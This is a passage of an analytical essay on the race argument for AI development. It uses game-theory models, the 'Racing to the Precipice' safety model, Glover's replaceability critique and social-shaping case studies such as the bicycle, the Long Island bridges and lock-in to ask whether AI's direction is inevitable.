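The companies make a similar argument about each other. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reported Amodei's view that voluntary action by a single company would not be enough. Two of his main competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, supported the call, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement. Trump called it a hoax and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, suspected "regulatory capture", meaning the leading companies wanted rules that would hobble newer rivals. Sacks wrote that if their unreleased models were so frightening, they should slow down and "stop pretending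 you need anyone else's permission".

Sacks's advice is hard to reconcile with Trump's and Johnson's position. If one American developer followed it, the country could keep its lead because the others would carry on. If all the leading developers followed it, the United States would slow down, which the President and the Speaker said it must not do. Sacks might reply that they will not all follow it, and he would probably be right. But he would then be accepting the companies' point that each of them is watching the others.

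### A race with and without accidents

A small example from game theory shows how much the race argument depends on what the players stand to lose. Two states each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2, because neither gains a lead and both have spent heavily. The numbers are invented, but they fit the situation Trump and Johnson described.

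Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing gets it 4 points instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the race argument is correct within it.

Now suppose that racing can cause an accident that takes 10 points from each state, whichever one caused it. The chance of an accident is 0.2 if one state races and 0.25 if both do. A state that races alone expects 4 − 2 = 2 points, and the state that held back expects 1 − 2 = −1. If both race, each expects 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. In the last column below, the chance of an accident when both race is 0.4 instead of 0.25.

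| | No accidents | Accident risk 0.2 or 0.25 | Accident risk 0.2 or 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races | 4 to the racer, 1 to the other | 2 to the racer, −1 to the other | 2 to the racer, −1 to the other |
| Both race | 2 each | −0.5 each | −2 each |

In the middle column, each state's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If the rival holds back, a state gets 3 by holding back and 2 by racing. If the rival races, it gets −1 by holding back and −0.5 by racing. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side prefers to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* − (1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 1, on average, and racing is worth 2*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*), or 2.5*p* − 0.5. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is more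 than one third.

In the last column, racing is a mistake even against a rival that is certain to race, because holding back brings −1 and racing brings −2. The rival is no different, but a second racer now adds so much danger that it loses more than it gains by joining in.

Knowing that a rival will race is therefore not enough to decide whether to race, because the best response is to race in the first two versions of the game but to hold back in the third. Someone who makes the race argument also needs to estimate how much danger their own side's racing would add.

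Whether a state should join a race already under way depends on how much danger it would add, not on the total danger. By joining, it gains 1 point but loses 10 times the amount its own racing adds to the chance of an accident, so joining stops being worthwhile when that amount exceeds 0.1. If the chance of an accident were 0.9 with one racer and 0.95 with two, a state would still do better to race against a racing rival. A government could therefore rationally join a race that it believes will probably end in disaster. Trusting the rival also becomes more attractive at these odds, because each side has so much to gain if both hold back. Restraint is the better choice if there is even a 6 per cent chance that the rival will hold back.

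Bessent's view strengthens the case for racing. Suppose a state that holds back alone gets −8 before accidents are counted, instead of 1, because coming second is ruinous. In the middle version of the game, it should then hold back only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that its rival will too. In the last version, racing again becomes the best reply to a racing rival. This is the strongest form of the race argument, and general appeals to cooperation don't answer it. Critics have to show that second place is less terrible than Bessent thinks, that racing is more dangerous than the game assumes, or that each side can give the other very good evidence of restraint.

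In another version, the chance of an accident is only 0.05 if one state races and 0.3 if both do. A state that races alone then gets 3.5, which is more than it gets if both hold back. But if its rival is certain to race, it gets 0.5 by holding back and −1 by racing. This is the game of chicken, named after drivers who speed towards each other until one swerves. Each side wants to convince the other that it will never give way. In that situation, a leader who announces that the country must win at any cost may be bargaining, so the announcement is weak evidence of what the leader would do if the other side raced too.

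### Which game are the players in?

The American government says it sees some shared danger. A week after his Breitbart remarks, Bessent told Axios that the United States was open to discussing shared AI risks with China, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*. In November he described a dialogue in which the two governments would compare ways of testing advanced models and tell each other about serious incidents. It included no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Discussing the risks without agreeing to slow down makes sense for a government that thinks accidents are possible but that falling behind would be worse.

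But the two sides had little trust in each other. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reported that Trump thought a slowdown would benefit China, while Chinese state media called the proposal an American strategy of containment. These views conflict, but if each side thinks a joint slowdown is the other's trick, its estimate of *p* will be low, and in an assurance game that is enough to keep both racing. China's actual aims are a separate question.

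Companies answer to the same courts and legislatures, which can penalize them for racing, but no court has similar power over the United States and China. In the version without accidents, a penalty of more than 1 point for racing would make every company hold back. Sacks pointed to a similar penalty when he reminded the companies of their "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Liability makes a company pay for some of the harm it causes others, so it may slow the company down even if its competitors keep racing.

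The prisoner's dilemma also offers an answer to Trump's question about why an industry would ask for regulation. Each company gets 3 if everyone has to hold back and 2 if everyone races, so it has reason to ask for a rule that it would not follow alone. But a company that already leads might ask for the same rule to stay ahead, as Sacks suspected. The terms of the request would be better evidence of the motive than the request itself, since rules that apply only to the most capable models would do little to keep small newcomers out.

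Johnson was worried about rivalry between states. A rule that binds every American developer might end the race among them and still let China catch up. In remarks at the White House on 29 September, published as *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026), he presented a voluntary accord in which the companies promised internal controls and outside review. He wanted to balance safety and the benefits of AI against "the necessity of maintaining our edge over China". This position is coherent if the lead is small and valuable. If the lead were larger, the country could give up some of it for safety, and the race argument would be much weaker.

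A game with two moves leaves out a great deal. Real states choose again every year, they can go faster or slower, and nobody knows the probabilities. Repetition usually helps cooperation, because a side that cheats can expect the other to retaliate later. It helps much less if one side thinks it might soon win for good.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early formal model of several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. The team then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

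A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins if *e* = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1. Bessent's remark about the day after tomorrow, taken literally, roughly amounts to the second view.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each of *n* teams then chooses the same level of safety and has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the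 cut makes disaster more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ* is at least as large as *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

In the formula, more teams and more enmity mean less safety, which partly explains what people say about races. A higher *μ* means more safety, because skill then decides most of the race and a team gains little by skimping on precautions. The table gives the chance of disaster for a few combinations, calculated from the paper's formulas.

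| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (*μ*) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The surprising result is that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble on fewer precautions. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team takes fewer precautions whenever the runner-up is close behind. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought researchers knew so little about how hard AI would be that they were in effect ignorant of their own capabilities. AI developers now publish their results on standard tests, so they are closer to the public case than they were then.

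Rivals still have reason to talk, because in the assurance game a state needs to know whether its rival intends to hold back. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the danger comes from knowing how close the rival is to winning. But a state that learns one tends to learn the other, since an inspector who checks that a laboratory has stopped work will probably also find out how far it had got. Armstrong and colleagues noticed this tension and warned that secrecy can make it hard to build the trust an agreement needs.

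They recommended reducing enmity between teams, for instance through joint projects and shared discoveries, and encouraging teams to merge. Extra teams usually add danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams gamble, and when many teams compete, the winner is unlikely to be a weak one. They also suggested steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage, which assumes that people can choose the direction of the technology.

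Some of the model's assumptions overstate the danger of a race. No team can decline to build the AI or agree with the others to go slowly, and safety is purely a handicap, whereas a company whose customers want reliable software may gain from some kinds of care. Other assumptions understate the danger. Only the winner can cause a disaster, so the model ignores accidents along the way, and it leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. We can't use the model to estimate how likely an AI disaster is. It does show that a race isn't necessarily dangerous, since in the last row of the table two bitter enemies who know nothing of each other's capability both choose complete safety.

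### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

People who make the race argument often use replaceability, premise 3 of the adaptation argument, to excuse work they admit the world would be better off without. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined replaceability in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons while agreeing that the country should not do such research at all.

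The excuse covers an alarming number of cases, including those of hired killers and police torturers, since someone else would always take the job. Yet Glover thinks it is difficult to answer for anyone who judges actions by their consequences. He rejects the popular reply of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. If the question ignores how others will behave, it can lead to terrible decisions. A state in a balance of terror might disarm because the world would be better if every state did, and then face annihilation because no other state had done so. If the question does take others' behaviour into account, it becomes the original question of what will happen if this one person acts.

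He thinks an honest count of side effects is more promising. The scientist who turns down the weapons job can look for more useful work, while the person who takes it instead may never have cared about being useful. Refusing on principle also makes such work a little less respectable among colleagues and lets the scientist campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job planning to work as slowly as possible has to deceive constantly, and it is hard to keep that deceit out of the rest of life.

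Glover accepts that the balance varies from case to case. An obscure scientist with a large family to feed and no other prospects may influence nobody by refusing a job. If an equally able person is waiting for it, the balance could favour taking it. The excuse works when the replacement is prompt and just as good and nobody else notices the refusal, so it works badly for anyone as prominent as Bertrand Russell, whose refusal people would have noticed.

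A junior engineer at an AI company may well resemble the obscure scientist, but a leading company does not. Its withdrawal could delay the next advance by up to the length of its lead over its nearest competitor, or by less if that competitor hires its staff.

The delay may be longer if the competitor learns from the leader. *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026) reports that Bessent told Congress that Chinese firms "distill" American models, meaning they train their own models on the American models' answers. Bessent concluded that America should develop more open-source AI. But to the extent that he was right about distillation, Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, so slowing American development would somewhat slow Chinese development too. It is hard to say by how much, since Chinese companies also do a great deal of original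 work.

Glover pays special attention to what he calls spirals, in which the number of people doing something affects how many others will do it. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls and more people sell. A small party that wins more votes looks more likely to win next time, and so attracts more voters. Restraint among AI developers could spread or collapse in the same way. Amodei said that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and by 15 September the heads of four competing companies had expressed some agreement with the broader call. Expressing agreement is easy, and Glover admits that people can seldom tell where a spiral begins or how fast it will go. But a company that ignores spirals in its reasoning has not shown that its choice makes no difference.

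Some contributions do seem too small to count. Glover responds with a story about 100 hungry bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. Troubled by conscience, they return the following week and each take a single bean from every bowl, which holds 100 beans. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that a person who supplies a hundredth of a harm is responsible for a hundredth of it. Many companies and investors that each bring a dangerous capability forward by a few days would be in the bandits' position. The principle does not apply where there is a sharp threshold, as in an election where one more vote would not change the result.

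A person can also refuse without claiming that refusing will change anything. Glover discusses Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's principle, from his Nobel lecture, that a brave person lets the lie come into the world, but not through them. Glover admires people who live by this principle and notes that Solzhenitsyn's own example had large effects. But he doubts that it is a good guide to action, because it can put a person's own moral purity above what happens to other people.

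Glover's test case comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A traveller in South America comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives, and the soldiers offer to free nineteen if he will shoot one himself. Williams thought it far from obvious that the traveller should accept, while Glover thinks that refusing in order to protect one's integrity would be self-indulgent. A company that builds frontier AI to stop a less careful rival from getting there first is making a similar bargain. But unlike the traveller, the company has to guess what will happen if it refuses. It may also make its rival hurry by joining the race, whereas the traveller's accepting does not lead the soldiers to take more captives.

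## The social-science critique and the question of whose choices set the direction

The race argument assumes that AI can develop in only one direction, so rivals differ only in speed. Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, has long objected that governments talk about innovation in general this way. They ask how fast the country is going and who is ahead, but rarely which way it is going, who chose that direction or what else was possible. A government that wants bigger harvests can pay companies to engineer new seeds, or it can pay farmers and scientists to crossbreed varieties and take better care of the soil. Both are innovation, so a minister who favours innovation still has to choose between them. Stirling calls this neglected issue directionality.

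Directionality challenges premise 2 of the adaptation argument, that a technology's form and uses will be much the same whoever builds it. The challenge comes from a research tradition called the social shaping of technology, which explains the form of machines by social, economic and political choices as well as technical limits. Most of its evidence comes from case studies, and a case study counts against premise 2 only if another design was really available.

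### The bicycle before it looked natural

The best-known case is the bicycle, which the sociologists Pinch and Bijker used in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984) to criticise ordinary histories of invention. Those histories arrange old machines in a line that leads to the modern one and treat the rest as amusing mistakes. Pinch and Bijker call the straight line a "retrospective distortion". Nobody could see such a line in the 1880s. The high-wheeled "Ordinary", later nicknamed the penny-farthing, had several serious rivals, and manufacturers sold some of the safer high-wheelers. Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879, which has a prominent place in the usual story, failed commercially.

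To explain why some designs survived, they ask which groups cared about the bicycle and what problem each group saw in it. Athletic young men liked the high front wheel because it was daring, and makers built them even higher ones. Others thought it was dangerous, since a large stone could throw the rider over the handlebar, and for them makers lowered the wheel or moved the saddle back. Women were not supposed to ride the high-wheeler. In 1885 a magazine advised a young lady that cycling was not in itself sinful and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church. Some people hated bicycles so much that they threw stones at the riders and pushed sticks into the wheels.

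Dunlop and other supporters of the air-filled tyre offered it as a cure for vibration, but sporting cyclists on high-wheelers did not think vibration was a problem. Most engineers thought the tyre was a monstrosity, and the public laughed at it. Then somebody fitted it to a racing bicycle, which outpaced every rival, and before long no serious racer used anything else. The racers and the public accepted the tyre because it was fast, which had not been its purpose. Pinch and Bijker use "closure" for the point at which the arguing stops and a design settles.

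This case damages determinism less than its reputation suggests. The tyre won because it was faster, and its speed did not depend on anybody's opinion. Pinch and Bijker answer that people did not have to judge bicycles by speed, and that a racetrack may be a poor guide to ordinary roads. A later episode supports them. In 1933 the French racer Francis Faure broke the record for the distance cycled in an hour on a recumbent bicycle, which is ridden lying back. The following year cycling's governing body excluded recumbents from its races. Perhaps they would never have become popular anyway, since drivers find it harder to see a rider so close to the ground, but it was the governing body's definition of a bicycle that kept the faster machine out of its races.

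AI developers also judge their products by tests that people choose. A test that counts how many tasks a system can finish alone favours one kind of design, while a test of how much better a nurse works with the system's help may favour another. Mathematics and engineering limit what can score well on either test, but they do not determine which test a company designs for.

### The low bridges of Long Island

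Langdon Winner went further in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), arguing that people can build a political arrangement into a physical object, which then maintains the arrangement long after they have gone. His famous example was about two hundred overpasses on the parkways of Long Island, New York, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. He wrote that Robert Moses, the official who built much of New York's road and park system, had the overpasses built low to keep buses off the parkways. Poor and black New Yorkers, who often depended on buses, would find it hard to reach the beaches.

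The story may be wrong, though many writers on technology have repeated it. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced it to Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses and found that it depended on two conversations. One was with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses. The other, almost half a century after the event, was with a regional planner who recalled buying a yardstick and measuring one of the bridges. Joerges pointed out that parkways across the United States already excluded buses and lorries, with only one exception he could find, a road near Washington. Visitors without cars could also take ordinary roads, and Long Island had had a railway since 1877. Jones Beach remained a white beach even though Black visitors had ways of getting there, which suggests that the bridges were not the main reason.

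The planning historian Thomas Campanella then measured the bridges. In *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*, Campanella (2017) called the truth complex, and both sides have used his findings. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* cites him for the view that Moses copied his bridges from earlier parkways in Westchester County, where they were also low, and that the ban on commercial traffic was meant to keep the roads pleasant. But Campanella also compared the 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period and found that Moses's were substantially lower, according to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*.

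The measurements make Shapiro's account more believable, though they can't establish a motive. Bridges that blocked buses could still have served a purpose when a rule already banned them, because a later official could repeal the rule quickly but would need years to rebuild the bridges.

Even if Joerges is right about Moses, his explanation is also a case of social shaping. He thinks the bridges were low because American park designers saw parkways as places for private leisure driving and fitted each bridge to its natural surroundings. Engineering required neither choice, and people without cars could not use the parkways in any case. MacKenzie and Wajcman, who used the bridges against determinism in their introduction, would lose an example of a designer with bad intentions but not much of their argument. The dispute also shows how hard it is to infer a designer's intentions from the design.

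*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) retells another of Winner's examples, one that does not depend on anyone intending harm. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester, which was expensive to buy but cheap to run, and so suited large farms. The tomato industry lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. An organisation representing farm workers sued university officials for spending public money on a machine that helped a few private interests at the expense of workers and small farmers. The plaintiffs were questioning the direction of the research, asking why a public university had developed this machine rather than something small farms could use, but many people thought they were simply against progress.

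### Replacing workers or helping them

Social considerations can also affect a machine's internal design. MacKenzie and Wajcman's example is Edison's electric light, which had to compete with gas on price. Copper wire was one of the largest costs. The power that reaches a lamp is the voltage times the current, while the power lost in the wire is the square of the current times the wire's resistance. A lamp that takes half the current at twice the voltage gives the same light, and its wire needs only a quarter of the copper for the same loss. That requires a high-resistance filament, so Edison looked for one. Any competent rival would probably have made the same calculation, which supports the determinist view. But the result depended on the prices of copper and gas, and a society with other prices could sensibly have built a different lamp.

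The historian David Noble studied a choice that bears more directly on AI. After the Second World War, engineers had two ways of automating the machine tools that cut metal parts. In "record-playback", the machine recorded a skilled machinist's movements in making the first part by hand, then repeated them. In "numerical control", somebody in an office wrote out the movements as instructions. Noble argued that numerical control won partly because the US Air Force paid for it, and partly because managers wanted to take control of the work away from machinists. The Air Force also had a good technical reason, since it wanted aircraft parts too complicated to cut by hand. That explains the choice well for aircraft factories but much less well for ordinary workshops.

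In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson tell a thousand years of history as a series of such choices. They argue that a technology can raise productivity without ever raising wages, because wages depend on what one more worker would add to output, not on output per worker. They illustrate this with an old joke about the factory of the future, with two employees, a man and a dog. The man is there to feed the dog, and the dog is there to stop the man from touching the equipment. Output per worker in this factory is enormous, but a second man would add nothing, so nobody would pay to hire one.

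Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 chairs a day. The owner could install machines that let 10 workers make 1,200 chairs and leave nothing for an eleventh to do. Or the owner could buy better tools, so that the 100 workers make 1,200 chairs and one more worker would add another 10. Output is the same either way, but only the better tools give the owner a reason to compete for more workers. Acemoglu and Johnson add that even then wages rise only if workers can bargain for a share of the gains, which is why trade unions and democratic politics matter so much in the history they tell.

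The owner may well prefer the first factory, which has 90 fewer wages to pay. Acemoglu and Johnson think that firms in the United States automate too much partly because of tax, which they put at roughly 25 per cent on labour and 5 per cent on equipment and software. At those rates, a worker who costs $100 before tax costs the firm $125, while a $110 machine costs it $115.50. The firm buys the machine even though the worker is cheaper before tax. They call automation that puts people out of work without saving much "so-so automation", and self-service checkouts are a typical example. They would tax labour and capital more evenly and subsidise tools that make workers more useful.

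This is probably the most practical version of the critique, because it identifies a decision and the legislature that could change it. But the tax matters in the example only because the worker and the machine cost nearly the same. If the machine cost $10, the firm would buy it under any tax system a legislature is likely to pass. Barnett and colleagues predict that AI agents will become that cheap for almost every job. If they are right, evening out taxes will do little to preserve the tools that assist workers. Acemoglu and Johnson's argument is much stronger for the many uses of AI that are only slightly better than what they replace.

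### How an open choice closes

People who say that nobody can now change a technology are sometimes right, even when the technology was never inevitable. Thomas Hughes, who studied the growth of electric power networks, proposed technological momentum as a position between determinism and the view that society alone shapes technology. As a technical system grows, it accumulates equipment, debts, organisations and people whose skills are worth little elsewhere, and then influences society more than society influences it.

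One of his examples is a dam at Muscle Shoals, Alabama. The United States government began it during the First World War to power the production of nitrates for explosives, but the war ended before the dam was finished. Nobody needed the explosives any more, but the government had already built so much of the expensive project that it wanted another use for it. After years of argument, Congress made the dam part of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power and development scheme, in 1933.

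The economist Brian Arthur described a related process, lock-in, which occurs when a product becomes more attractive as more people use it. In a simple version of his model, with invented numbers, customers arrive one at a time in random order, half of them preferring system A and half system B. Each gets 10 points from the system they prefer or 7 from the other, plus a point for every earlier customer who chose the same system. At first they all buy what they prefer. But once A is four customers ahead, everybody buys A from then on, because even those who prefer B do better with A, since 7 plus 4 is more than 10.

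Each system starts with an even chance of taking the whole market. If the first two customers happen to prefer A, its chance rises to 75 per cent. An observer who arrives later and sees only A could easily conclude that it was bound to win. Intervening also becomes harder as A's lead grows. Before the first sale, anyone who wanted to help B could persuade a customer who prefers A to choose B by offering slightly more than 3 points. When A is 100 customers ahead, it takes more than 97 points to persuade even a customer who prefers B.

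It is uncertain how often important technologies get locked in this way. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David thought had survived because typists had learned it and offices had bought it. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that the evidence for a better keyboard was thin, and that the rival keyboard's inventor may have been involved in some of the tests. They may well be right that markets seldom lock in something much worse than the alternative. Even so, lock-in counts against inevitability, because the model requires only that either of two systems could have won.

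In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that governments can easily change a technology when it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, change has become expensive and slow. His example was the motor car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. The commissioners could not foresee suburbs where people would need a car.

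To keep control possible, Collingridge recommended choices that people can easily correct, even if those choices are a little less efficient. A hospital could follow his advice by signing a one-year contract for AI transcription instead of a ten-year one, and by keeping its records in a format that other suppliers can read. A government could avoid depending on one supplier. His advice is harder to apply to mistakes that could cause an irreversible disaster.

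Winner had also written that "the original flexibility vanishes for all practical purposes" after the first commitments. If he and Collingridge are right, the advice to adapt becomes more reasonable as a technology ages. It is most harmful early on, because it discourages people from making changes while they are still easy to make.

Joseph Weizenbaum, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist, thought that society had come to need computers because it had adopted them. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he responded to the common view that the computer had arrived just in time, since banks, welfare offices and air defence could not otherwise have handled the growing volume of information after the war. Weizenbaum replied that these institutions might have changed instead, perhaps by dividing the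 work among smaller local bodies. In his account, computers let them stay much as they were, and they then grew until they could not work without computers. We can't check what they would have done otherwise, but a society's present dependence on a machine is poor evidence that it always needed one.

### Who gains from calling AI inevitable?

Weizenbaum called the myth of inevitability a powerful "tranquilizer of the conscience", because people who believe in it no longer feel responsible for what they do. An engineer who thinks a surveillance system will exist anyway can work on it without much worry. This psychological claim applies to sincere believers as well as cynics. Critics of the AI industry often add a political claim, that companies call AI inevitable to discourage legislators from restricting it.

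Leach looked for evidence of this in six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach classified the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped passages from the hearings by theme. Three beliefs kept coming up: that AI would bring tremendous benefits, that it was inevitable, and that American companies were building it in line with American values. According to Leach, industry witnesses often voiced these beliefs, and senators took them up.

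William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA made the plainest claim of inevitability when he told the third hearing that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Cory Booker also said that nobody could put the genie back. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, compared AI to a gold rush and said of a proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach also counts the testimony of OpenAI's Sam Altman as an example, while admitting that Altman did not explicitly call AI inevitable. Altman contrasted releasing AI gradually, so that people could get used to it, with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once, but he did not mention the possibility of not building it.

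Senators and executives talked alike, but these quotations don't show that the senators took their language from the executives. Booker made his remark at the first hearing, before Dally had testified. The evidence of influence is a little stronger for claims about AI's benefits. Altman said at the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the second, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" and left out the qualification, but he could have heard the idea almost anywhere.

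Leach worked alone and gives examples without counting how often each belief came up, so the study doesn't show how common the theme of inevitability was. The study also seems to exaggerate the industry's presence. It describes ten of sixteen participants as industry representatives, but its appendix lists all 21 witnesses, only eight of them plainly in the technology industry. Several others had mixed or former ties to it. Two of the witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause.

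Leach also argues that belief in inevitability made Altman and Blumenthal unwilling to consider rules that would slow AI down or limit the companies' power. That is doubtful, because people can think that nobody will stop AI and still want the government to control it. At the first hearing Altman proposed a government agency to license the most capable models, and Blumenthal later put forward a licensing plan of his own with the Republican senator Josh Hawley. Blumenthal was also asking for regulation when he complained that the gold rush had too few law enforcers.

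Blumenthal's forecast that Congress would not act on a pause is more revealing, because as a senator he is one of the people who decide. He may have been right about his colleagues, but if enough of them reason the same way, each can truthfully say that a pause has no support.

Leach notices that the industry describes AI as unstoppable and also as so fragile that heavy regulation would stall it. A company can avoid the contradiction by saying that AI is certain to advance somewhere and that regulation would only decide where. The race with China then becomes an argument against regulation, but the company has conceded that regulation makes a difference.

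Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, found such language in three opposing camps, which makes the theory that it serves companies' interests look weaker than if companies alone used it. They took one manifesto from each camp and compared what the texts said about the future, society, technology and people's power to change things. They chose a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for those who fear that AI will destroy humanity, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* for those who want AI to develop faster, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) for critics concerned with present harms.

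They conclude that all three are deterministic. MIRI expects superintelligent AI to wipe people out unless governments agree on a way to halt its development. Andreessen rejects determinism by name, but treats free markets and more technology as the only route to prosperity. DAIR expects AI to keep reinforcing inequality unless communities organise against it.

Most of this isn't determinism in the sense that matters for the adaptation argument. A doctor who says that a patient will die without an operation is recommending the operation, not telling the patient to adapt to death. MIRI's and DAIR's forecasts have the same form. Oldenburg and Papyshev report that DAIR regards refusing to build a harmful system as a valid choice, which is nearly the opposite of claiming that the outcome is inevitable. Their use of the term "determinism" is so broad that they also find "a subtle determinism"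 in the European Union's AI Act, because it sorts AI systems into levels of risk in advance.

Oldenburg and Papyshev's comparison shows that each camp describes a future with very few ways out and then offers to lead people to one of them. This helps campaigners as well as companies, because people are more likely to support a plan if they think it is the only one. Oldenburg and Papyshev compare only one text from each camp, describe the result as a snapshot, and say they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers. Governments seem to present AI in a similar way. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite an earlier study by Bareis and Katzenbach, which found that official documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach feared that such promises lead to investments, and that governments then feel they must make the investments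 pay.

Oldenburg and Papyshev would prefer governments to test policies on a small scale, watch what AI actually does and revise the rules as they learn. This is sensible advice for harms that people can see and repair, but it runs into Collingridge's dilemma because a government that waits for evidence may find that the system has become too expensive to change. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge the related objection that some disasters would allow no second attempt. They answer that most AI failures so far have been visible and correctable, but leave open whether that will continue.

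### Interests, selection and the missing chooser

Dally gave the Senate reasons that anyone can check. He said that AI algorithms were widely published and that people could send software anywhere in the world at the press of a button. That was largely true of published software. But developers also need great numbers of specialised chips to train frontier models, and chips have to be physically shipped. Dally's company sells those chips, so the senators had good reason to ask what he had left out, even though his interest doesn't make him wrong.

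The determinist has a better objection to the case studies themselves. A historian who follows ten years of argument over a design will see the argument, but may miss the slower selection by competition that Dafoe described. People quarrelled over bicycle designs in the 1880s, yet in almost every country most bicycles now have air-filled tyres and two wheels of about the same size. The determinist can accept that the quarrels happened and say that they affected only when this design became standard.

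This is a serious point, but countries can also end up with the same design because they copied it after it became dominant. Places that chose early and separately are better evidence. In the 1890s Tokyo bought German generators that ran at 50 cycles a second, and Osaka bought American ones that ran at 60. Japan still uses 50 in the east and 60 in the west, which limited how much power western companies could send east after the 2011 earthquake. More than a century of competition has not removed the difference, because neither frequency is much better and switching would be very expensive.

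So selection probably decides the features that make a large difference to performance, and early choices can decide many of the rest. Competition strongly pushes developers to make AI more capable. It presumably has less effect on who may read a hospital's recordings or whether a developer must report accidents. Whether AI replaces workers or assists them depends on how much cheaper replacement turns out to be, which is why Acemoglu and Johnson disagree with Mechanize about it.

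Defenders of choice who say that society chose a technology can give the impression that everybody had a say. In Pinch and Bijker's approach, as the later study *The Social Construction of Technology* explains, design work ends once the relevant groups accept that the product works for them. But some groups never accept it, and the design settles anyway. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* questions whether the approach can deal adequately with conflict between groups. Winner complained in 1993 that the approach offered little account of people who suffer the effects of a technology but have no voice in its design. California's farm workers, for example, had a problem with the tomato harvester, but it would be strange to say that they helped choose it.

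The farmers did not have a free choice either. Once some of them had bought harvesters and cut their costs, a neighbour who went on hiring pickers risked going out of business. Each purchase was a sensible decision, but none of the farmers decided what would happen to the industry. The race argument describes the same difficulty, and critics can't remove it by pointing out that people made every decision.

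They can, however, look for the people whose decisions made the most difference. The farm workers did this when they sued university officials instead of the farmers, because the university had paid for the research and was not competing to sell tomatoes. In the AI industry, the chief executive of a leading company can change what it trains its models to do, within limits set by investors and competitors. A legislature can change the taxes on wages and software for every company at once. A trade union can negotiate over how an employer uses a machine, but the machinists in Noble's history had to negotiate over a design that the Air Force had already paid for.

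## Whether societies have refused technologies that rivals pursued

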